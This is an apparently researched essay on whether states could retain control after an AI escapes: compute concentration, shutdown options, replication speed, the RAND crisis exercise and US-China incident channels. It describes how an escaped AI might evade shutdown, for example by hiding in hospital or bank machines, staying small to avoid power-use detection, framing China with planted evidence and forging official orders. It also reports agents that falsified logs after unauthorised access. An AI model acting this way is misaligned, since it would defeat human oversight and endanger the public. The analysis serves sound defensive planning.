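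The general formula for a project's overall speed-up, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is 1/(*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*), where *p* is the share of the time that nobody can speed up and *s* is the speed-up of the rest. The same AI makes a project about 17 times faster if physical work takes 5% of the time, but only 1.25 times faster if it takes 80%. Hacking would be close to the first case, and building a shipyard to the second.

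But *p* isn't fixed. A superintelligence might replace some experiments with simulations, run others in parallel, or pick a design that needs less testing. It could also avoid most of the construction by taking over what people have already built. Pimpale notes, though, that a novel weapon may fail its first field test, and then the physical work starts again.

A factor of 4.8 could still be dangerous for a government whose procedures had not sped up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, imagines the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A government this rushed makes worse decisions, so an opponent can gain a great deal without making better decisions itself.

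### Does a lead widen by itself?

A small lead can become overwhelming only if the leader grows faster than the follower, because the ratio between two rivals stays constant when they grow at the same percentage rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect very fast growth. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI contribution rivals the human one, overall research effort grows at the AI rate. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years, followed by explosive industrial expansion.

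Whoever starts this growth first pulls away from everyone who has not. Suppose AI-run industry begins with 1% of the output of the rest of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. AI-run industry would overtake the rest in about seven years. That is very fast for an economy, but it gives governments seven years to notice and respond, which is hard to reconcile with a takeover by surprise.

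Growth in AI capability could be much quicker. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). Chan and colleagues offer the most detailed recent case for this. Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

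The argument begins with the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. A leading company employs thousands of researchers. The figure assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's, and a million extra researchers would often duplicate one another's work.

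Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating progress depends on two opposing effects. Better software gives the company more and better artificial researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. The ratio of these effects is *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1 and fades if *r* is below 1. Ho and Whitfill obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. These estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range extends well below 1.

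Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly AI would improve after full automation if the central estimates were right and nothing else got in the way. The first doubling of software quality would take four and a half months, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After roughly 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it does now, gaining in about five weeks what currently takes a year. On these figures, if a rival followed the same curve three months behind, the leader's software would be 1.6 times as good as the rival's near the start and about 11 times as good by the time the pace had risen tenfold, even though the rival would still be only three months behind.

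Several things could flatten this curve. Research needs computing power for experiments, and Chan and colleagues read Whitfill and Wu's data as ruling out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. A training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The estimates of *r* also come from a period when companies were buying far more chips every year, so some of the progress attributed to software may be due to hardware.

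Chan and colleagues also claim that states, companies and branches of government can hold one another in check only until one of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute" the rest. They are mainly thinking of a state or company that controls an AI this capable, but the claim would apply equally if nobody controlled the AI. It is plausible for checks that depend on understanding what the other side is doing. For example, a parliament can't supervise a ministry if it can't follow the ministry's plans, and a regulator can't inspect software that deceives its inspectors.

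Other checks don't require equal intelligence. A country with a few nuclear submarines can deter a much larger and cleverer enemy that can't find them, and a locked door can stop even a very intelligent person. Against checks like these, the claim holds only if the AI can use its intelligence to remove the physical obstacle. Chan and colleagues don't say how large a lead "vastly" implies, and they acknowledge that the spread of AI capabilities to other actors could help preserve checks on power. They cite an estimate from May 2026 that freely downloadable models were four months behind the best closed ones. Having models that far behind would give other actors quite a lot of protection if capability doubled every year, but little if it doubled every month.

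### How fast AI research is speeding up

All this depends on whether the feedback loop is already running and how strong it is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company hired no more people and bought no more computers. In their model, the answer depends on three quantities: how much research effort increases when AI gets better, how much algorithms improve in response, and how much better those algorithms make the AI. Progress keeps accelerating if the product of the three is greater than 1.

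They put the last two at about 1 and 6.5. The first must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the Epoch index has to make research about 15% more productive. To see how close companies are, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Over the roughly 16 points Claude had gained since early 2025, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point. That is below the 15% threshold, even though they think the engineers were probably exaggerating.

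Chan and colleagues' estimate of *r* is consistent with this, because it applies to a company that has automated all its research, while the 9% applies to companies that still depend on people. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to rise as models improve. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

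Newer measurements suggest the loop has become stronger. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and reported its findings in November 2026. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on abilities that are easy to test. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

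Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human help, less than a year away. A doubling of speed fits that forecast, but it also fits a one-time gain from handing routine work to machines. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer*, considers the extent and speed of future automation uncertain.

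Tests of AI systems doing research unaided suggest more modest abilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique did, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. According to Anthropic's own index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and people still supervised all of it.

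If these trends doubled the pace of progress everywhere, so that capability doubled every two months instead of every four, a three-month lead would multiply capability by 2.8 instead of 1.7. A factor of 8 would require the pace to double again. Progress would probably also speed up more in some fields than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in fields where a computer can check the answer, and only later, if at all, in fields where answers are harder to check. An uncontrolled AI's lead could therefore be overwhelming in hacking while it was still small in developing new weapons.

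## Could governments cut off or destroy the AI's computing power?

Even an AI with an overwhelming lead in hacking would have to run on chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. The case for expecting states to keep some power after a loss of control begins with this dependence. A government can legally enter buildings on its territory in an emergency, and it has police and soldiers who can do so by force. The AI would stop working if they disconnected the machines it runs on. If states could always do that, the argument that every hierarchy would lose power together would fail, because its third premise, that humans cannot shut the AI down, would be false.

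The more work the AI was doing, the harder its hardware would be to hide from governments. A system doing the work of millions of researchers would need some of the largest industrial sites in the world.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI locates data centres from satellite images and building permits, so foreign governments can presumably find them too. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 AI data centres with enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest sites, all in the United States, account for 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts. The biggest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, can draw 1.246 gigawatts. Texas has 15 of the tracked sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each.

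Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. AI developers often own few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent the vast majority of theirs, mainly from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government could therefore turn to the company that owns the chips even if the developer could no longer do anything about its model.

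An AI could hide in computing power that these figures miss. In September 2026, the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. The rest was at sites the database did not cover, many of them presumably smaller. Ownership figures don't show where chips are, since American companies also build abroad. Smuggling has taken some chips out of official view altogether. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the widely used Nvidia H100 AI chip, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. An escaped AI might not have the human buyers and ample time that the smugglers had, but the smuggling shows that some hardware is outside known buildings.

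The concentration of computing power also means that few governments have much of it to switch off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, and most countries have nothing close to either. Other governments would have to ask the US government to stop an AI running in Texas or Ohio.

### Stopping one site

The mildest measure is to order the owner to shut the machines down. This costs little, damages nothing and could take effect within minutes, provided that leaders decide in time and the staff obey. It works best when the government can identify the machines running the AI and has legal authority over them. If an American company runs a site in Malaysia, the US government can give orders to the company, but enforcing them at the site would fall to Malaysian police.

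If the owner cannot or will not comply, the government can tell the grid operator to cut the electricity. Most data centres have backup generators, so the machines would keep running until the fuel ran out or someone turned the generators off. A growing number of data centres may not depend on the grid at all. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses plan to build and operate their own off-grid power supplies. A government would then have to take over the power plant or stop its fuel, which would be slower than going through the grid operator, but a plant that large would be at least as hard to hide as the campus.

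A government could bomb a site that it cannot enter, such as one in a hostile country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an American compound in the desert for building superintelligence and point out that satellites could easily observe it and rivals could attack it. They mostly discuss states that threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, but the buildings would be just as vulnerable if nobody controlled the AI inside. They also recommend placing AI infrastructure far from cities, which would reduce deaths from an attack.

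A large air force could probably hit 99 data centers, but that would still leave roughly half of the world's AI computing power untouched. Most of the large data centers are in the United States, whose government could send engineers to shut them down instead. Bombing a site in another country without its consent would be an act of war. All these measures require knowing where the AI is running, so they would work well against an AI in a few known places and badly against one that had spread to thousands.

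### If the AI has already spread

The most detailed public study of that harder case is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It assumes that an AI has spread around the world or is about to, and that the authorities have established that it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government. The AI might also be able to function without human maintainers. The study considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, which leaves three: nuclear electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown, and using other AI against the uncontrolled one.

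A nuclear weapon exploded in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wiring on the ground and can destroy electronics. Each explosion's pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations. As an extreme example for the whole world, he supposes that a tenth of the Earth's land, about 15 million square kilometres, needs a strong pulse, which would take about 150 detonations.

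The number of weapons is only one of the obstacles. Vermeer lists four conditions that would all have to hold:

- The pulses would have to do enough damage. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large computing facilities may have better protection than most buildings. Nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it.
- The United States would need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them.
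- The AI would have to suffer more than humanity. The pulses could wreck the power grid, which people need to survive and to fight back, while an AI with backups or shielded robots might recover.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, although the operation would look to them exactly like a first strike.

Vermeer concludes that pulses may not be a viable option. He thinks that authorities who know where the AI is would probably do better to cut the power to a data centre cluster or a region. The case for pulses is therefore strongest when nobody knows where the AI is, but then nobody could check afterwards whether the pulses had destroyed it.

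An internet shutdown would be less violent. It would stop copies of the AI from coordinating and spreading, but wouldn't destroy them. One way to do it would be for the companies that run the internet's backbone to stop directing traffic. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the country.

The United States is better placed to shut down the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer considers this the more feasible option. However, many networks keep copies of directory information, so most lookups would still work for about a day. An AI might not need the directory,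 because it could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

Governments could also try to disconnect the internet. It has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and companies have laid or planned more than 600 submarine cables. A small share of these facilities carries much of the traffic, so damaging them could slow the AI down considerably. But Vermeer judges that nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet fast enough to matter. Satellites and private links would remain, and a very capable AI might find routes through them. Disconnection would also deprive payments, traffic control, industrial plants and military units of a network they depend on, and people would have to coordinate the hunt for surviving copies of the AI without it.

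The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI, of which Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power to deny it to the uncontrolled AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the uncontrolled AI and remove them. He considers such tools relatively more likely to work than pulses or a shutdown, but highly speculative. A hunter that waits for human permission may be too slow to win, while one with enough freedom to win might itself escape control. The hunter's large advantage would be that people could give it whole data centres, while the uncontrolled AI would have to steal its computing power machine by machine.

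Vermeer suggests layering several measures because none is enough by itself, and he thinks even the combination might fail. He concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential.

States may still have options that Vermeer's study didn't assess. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he calls these likely critical elements of an overall strategy. He also considers only what the United States could do alone, and argues that governments that had planned together before a crisis would have more options. The study is therefore good evidence that no single government can cut off an AI's computing power worldwide, but it provides much less evidence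 about what a group of governments could do quickly if they shared a list of data centre locations.

### What an attack would leave

Suppose an uncontrolled AI has 1,000,000 chips and needs eight to run each copy of itself, so it can run 125,000 copies at once. If governments found and destroyed 90% of the chips, the AI could still run 12,500 copies on the remaining 100,000.

| Share of chips destroyed | Chips left | Copies left | Doublings needed to recover |
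|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 12,500 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 125 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 12 | 13.3 |

If each chip is about as powerful as an H100, the AI in this example starts as one of the world's larger users of AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world was running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used about 1.7 million. The AI still has substantial computing power after the attack. For comparison, the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024 had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

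If the AI lost most of its computing power, it could do much less work, but each surviving copy would have the same skills as before, so the AI might still be able to do every kind of task it could do earlier. By contrast, an army that lost 90% of its soldiers would lose most of its pilots, engineers and commanders, and could probably no longer fight as an army.

If each copy worked at 100 times human pace, 12,500 copies would do as much work as 1.25 million people. Hendrycks and colleagues use that speed in a hypothetical self-accelerating research programme, in which 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which gives a similar figure, about 1.2 million, when scaled down from OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 to 100,000 chips. This second figure should probably be somewhat lower, because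 OpenAI is likely to have had more chips by the time the estimate was made. Both figures assume that the copies are as good as human experts and don't keep duplicating one another's work.

A workforce of that size could search thousands of networks at once for vulnerabilities, write convincing messages to many officials, and steal money. North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and an AI might use the same methods on a larger scale. They also describe how an AI could spy through cameras and private messages to find material for blackmail.

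The copies would find it harder to build a better AI, since chips used for experiments could not run copies at the same time. Training also works best with many chips at one site, and the surviving 100,000 would probably be scattered. The copies would also need robots or people to guard buildings and replace burnt-out transformers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that an AI could eventually hack humanoid robots to gain a physical foothold, but they describe current ones as rudimentary. In the near term, an AI reduced to 12,500 copies might therefore resemble an enormous criminal organisation more than a government, able to hurt states badly but still vulnerable to them.

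That contest might not stay even, because the AI could acquire more chips. If it doubled its holdings every month, it would recover from losing 90% of them in a little over three months and from losing 99.9% in ten. At that rate, an attack that left some chips intact would delay the AI, and each further tenfold reduction in the number left would add a little over three months to the delay.

Governments could use that time to make it harder for the AI to buy, rent or steal chips. Cloud companies could make renting difficult by checking who their customers are, and owners of stolen machines tend to notice when a large number stop doing their normal work. Electricity use could also reveal the AI. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, 1,000,000 chips would need about 845 megawatts. The 12,500 surviving copies would together need about 84 megawatts, more than some of the sites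 that Epoch AI tracks. But a single copy would need about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so satellites and grid operators would not find it by its power use.

An AI in hiding would therefore have to choose between staying small and risking discovery. This gives states some lasting power even if they never find the last copy, since they might be able to keep the AI from growing. Whether that would be enough depends on how dangerous 12 or 125 copies are, and the answer could change. If better software let each copy run on four chips instead of eight, every figure in the table's third column would double without the AI acquiring more chips.

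Governments could also protect what the surviving copies would attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND proposal to design practical safeguards for America's critical and digital infrastructure against a future superintelligence. Unlike most plans for power cuts or bombing, such defences, if they worked, would also help against a superintelligence that obeyed a hostile state or a company trying to seize power.

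Destroying chips would also deprive people of computing power they could use themselves. If the uncontrolled AI held 1 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, people would still have 15 times as many as it did. If they recaptured 900,000 of the AI's chips instead of destroying them, they would have 159 times as many. They could use the chips to run defensive AI, search for hidden copies of the uncontrolled AI and repair software. This would help only if the AI systems that still obeyed people were nearly as capable as the uncontrolled one, and if the people using them could be sure of their obedience. If both conditions held, a government that bombed every large data centre would lose its best means of fighting the uncontrolled AI.

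### Threatening to pull the plug

A government that could cut off an AI's computing power might win concessions without doing so, since an AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to bargain with whoever could stop it. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* proposes kill switches as a form of democratic leverage. In its scenario, a network of AI agents has escaped its developers but has judged it too risky to design a more capable successor. People therefore face an opponent of roughly human ability for some time, which gives them a better chance to bargain than a fast takeoff would.

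A threat to cut off or destroy the AI's computing power can work only if the AI believes that people can and would carry it out, and that they will leave it running if it complies. An AI that expected people to switch it off anyway would gain nothing by making concessions. A threat also gives the AI time to copy itself elsewhere. If people warn that they will cut power to a data centre at noon tomorrow, the AI has until then to do so.

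A government could reduce this last problem by isolating the data centre from the network before negotiating. The AI could not then leave, and the government could wait. Against an AI that already had copies in other countries, the threat of destruction would be much weaker, since the government could destroy only some of them. But an AI that stood to lose 90% of its computing power might still prefer a deal to years of rebuilding, even if it was sure to survive.

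### Why the lever weakens with time

On the first day, the AI may be running in one building, where one person with access to the power supply could stop it completely. How long this remains true depends partly on whether AI systems can copy themselves to new machines and keep the copies running. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, METR, 2024) analyses this possibility, and Vermeer cites it as one of the scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies.

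The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives later results, from the third quarter of 2025, on RepliBench, a set of tests of the steps a model would need to complete to spread by itself. Models were improving at several steps, such as obtaining computing power without help, but only in controlled and simplified environments. AISI tests the steps one at a time, often with simulated versions of outside services such as cloud providers. Failing some of the steps probably means a model can't spread by itself, but passing them all doesn't show that it could carry out the whole sequence in the real world.

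Those results are more than a year old, and newer models are probably better. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face reached the internet without authorisation, which is one thing an escaping AI would have to do. But breaking into a company's servers for a few days is much easier than keeping a large model running on them while the owner tries to remove it.

If an AI could spread quickly, a short delay might decide whether the authorities could shut it down. Suppose an AI starts at one site and the number of sites doubles every day. The authorities can close 20 sites a day, and the remaining sites double overnight. If they start after five days, there are 32 sites. They close 20, and the remaining 12 become 24. They close 20 more, and the remaining 4 become 8, which they close on the third day. If they start one day later, there are 64 sites. They close 20, but the remaining 44 become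 88. They close 20 more, and the remaining 68 become 136. They can close every site only if they start when there are fewer than 40, twice the number they can close in a day.

Real growth would slow as the AI ran out of machines it could break into, and the authorities might learn to work faster. But the example shows how a government with powerful tools could fail by starting a day late. If preparation let the authorities close 40 sites a day instead of 20, they could start on the sixth day and still win.

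Cutting off an AI's computing power would also do more damage as society comes to depend on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this dependence could develop without any escape or attack, through the same competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI that worries Aguirre. AI systems begin by writing emails, then run projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too complicated for people to follow, while employees lose the skills they would need to take over again. They write, "The cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". The result resembles the electricity grid, which a government could turn off but almost never would.

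Growing dependence on an AI raises the amount of evidence a government would need to justify shutting it down. If a shutdown costs *C* and would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe costing *L*, the government should order one when the probability of catastrophe is above *C*/*L*. If *C* is $10 billion and *L* is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.1%, so even a slight suspicion justifies acting. If growing dependence raises *C* to $1 trillion, the threshold is 10%. The government would still have the same technical means and legal authority to shut the AI down, but it would need far more evidence before using them, and an AI that behaved well most of the time might never provide it. If the catastrophe could kill everyone, *L* is so large that the threshold stays low, though ministers facing a certain economic collapse might not accept that reasoning.

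An escaped AI could deter a shutdown by running on machines that hospitals or banks also used, because cutting the power would then harm patients and depositors. The AI might not even have to move if it was a new version of a system that those institutions already relied on. In that case, there might never be a time when a shutdown was clearly necessary and would cause little harm.

Governments could slow or partly reverse this decline. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states track advanced chips, for instance by monitoring shipments and adding features that report a chip's location. The proposal is mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and smugglers, but governments could use the same records to work out where to look for an escaped AI. Countries could also agree in advance on who will shut down which sites. If they kept hospitals, payments and food deliveries able to run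 for some weeks without AI, a shutdown would do less harm and the threat of one would be more credible.

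## Would governments know what was happening and still be obeyed?

A government with the means to cut off an AI's computing power would first have to find out that it needed to use them. The people at the switches would then have to do as it told them. There are roughly six steps between the first sign of trouble and a successful shutdown:

1. **Detection:** someone notices that a system is out of control.
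2. **Attribution:** investigators work out who or what is behind the damage.
3. **Decision:** leaders choose a response.
4. **A trusted order:** the order reaches the people who must act, and they can tell that it is genuine.
5. **Compliance:** they carry it out.
6. **Confirmation:** someone checks that it worked.

If each of the six steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds only 53% of the time. An intelligent opponent could push that lower by concentrating on the weakest step. Governments could raise it by adding backups. If every step had a second method that was just as reliable and failed independently of the first, each step would succeed 99% of the time and the chain 94%. The backups would help much less if one attack could disable both methods, for example because the emergency telephones used the same network as the ordinary ones.

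### Noticing that something is wrong

Governments mostly depend on AI developers to detect a loss of control. Somani and colleagues found that current methods rely on tests before a model's release and the developers' own monitoring afterwards, with little checking by independent evaluators. A model may behave differently in a test than in use. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can modify it and run it unmonitored. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger. They suggest that governments consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and that developers hold regular exercises to practise deciding when to raise the alarm.

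An AI might also hide what it was doing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. They were discovered, but a more capable system might stay hidden for longer.

Even obvious damage can be hard to interpret, as a series of American outages in November 2026 showed. The Post Millennial's *Trump fires cyber chief Sean Cairncross after outages hit airports, banks, NSA* lists them. Microsoft's email and meeting services began to fail on 12 November. The next day, a communications fault stopped departures at airports across the country for more than four hours. The following week, Apple users and customers of three large banks reported problems, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline.

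On 18 November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a congressional hearing that officials had found no evidence of a common attacker. He blamed maintenance and technical changes. The airport failure, for instance, began with the installation of a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. Investigators had reproduced the fault but did not yet know why the router had behaved that way.

Real attacks also occurred in the same period, including one on a supplier of website software that affected 178 sites, among them CNN's and Zoom's. So a week of unrelated faults can look like a coordinated attack, and an AI could hide its sabotage by making it look like one more fault, such as botched maintenance. PBS News' *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026) reports that President Trump replaced the country's top cybersecurity official after the outages, so a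 real crisis that week would have coincided with a change of leadership.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Once a government knows it is under attack, it has to work out who is attacking. Some of the best evidence on how officials might handle this comes from a crisis exercise at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants did not have to prepare. They played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

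Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The third run had one official among its 12 participants, while all 11 in the fourth were officials. RAND invited serving officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies.

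The scenario begins in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half takes place a week later, when the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

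The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- **China:** they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- **An uncontrolled AI:** they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

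They considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week.

An AI could exploit this by planting false evidence. Suppose investigators start by giving China a 45% probability, terrorists 45% and an uncontrolled AI 10%. They then find Chinese hacking tools in the malicious code. They would expect to find such tools 60% of the time if China was responsible, 5% if terrorists were, and 60% if an AI was, because it might plant them to frame China. The probability that China did it rises to 77%, and the probability that an AI did rises to 17%. The investigators are now much surer that China is to blame, but the evidence doesn't help them distinguish China from the AI, because China is still 4.5 times as likely as the AI, the same ratio as before the discovery.

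Participants identified several measures that made sense for leaders to take whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. An AI that kept governments uncertain might therefore get them to attack one another, which could serve it better than attacking them directly.

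The participants also found that they lacked much of what they needed to act. In every run they questioned whether the United States could carry out a large-scale shutdown of connected machines. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors. Many noted that AI expertise was concentrated in private companies. The government would also depend on the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. In the second half, participants in every run wanted to counterattack but were unsure how, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many thought that if an AI was behind the attack, it had already spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

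The two groups that discussed how to address the public disagreed about what civilians should do. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In Weber's terms, a state would keep its monopoly on legitimate force if it authorised civilians to smash robots, but would start to lose it if they did so against orders to stay indoors.

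The exercise provides little evidence about whether governments would win. The designers stipulated that the AI had already spread worldwide by the second half, so the participants had no chance to stop it early, and their pessimism partly reflects that assumption. But the scenario also made the committee's task easier by giving it a firm attribution after one week. Nobody simulated the effects of the measures the participants recommended, or played the engineers and soldiers who would have to carry them out. The results are also observers' summaries of four discussions among Americans, with small changes to the scenario between runs. They are good evidence of what informed people would want to know in such a crisis and how little of it they expect to know.

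### Warning the other side

All four groups thought they would need China's help against an uncontrolled AI, and that a back channel would be useful if the U.S. and Chinese governments set it up before a crisis. The two governments have been trying to do something similar for three years. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) says they first discussed the dangers of AI at a high level in 2023, near San Francisco. At talks in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. But in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed both governments.

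After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in September 2026, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reproduces their statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff. He thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either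 country.

Little of this was publicly settled by late November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. Trump then announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no further details. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working.

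A working channel would carry messages quickly, but the recipient might not believe them. If Beijing told Washington that an uncontrolled AI had carried out an attack, Washington would have to consider that a guilty Chinese government would send the same message. Beijing would be more convincing if it did something a guilty government would avoid, such as sharing the AI's code, admitting American investigators or shutting down its own data centres. These steps are easier between officials who already know one another, so *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Knowing each other's voices would also help officials detect any messages an AI might forge on the channel.

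### Getting an order through

The same problem arises within a country. Participants in one run of the RAND exercise pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government could not rely on its usual ways of reaching companies and allies. They wanted a separate channel they could trust. Secrecy alone is not enough, since the NSA's classified network failed in November during what the agency called scheduled maintenance.

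An AI that could imitate officials might also send fake orders alongside real ones, which would give anyone who disliked an order an excuse to ignore it. The most robust safeguard is for people to meet in person, because software that can imitate a minister's voice on the telephone cannot easily imitate a longtime colleague face to face. Governments could also agree on code words in advance, write them on paper and never type them into a computer.

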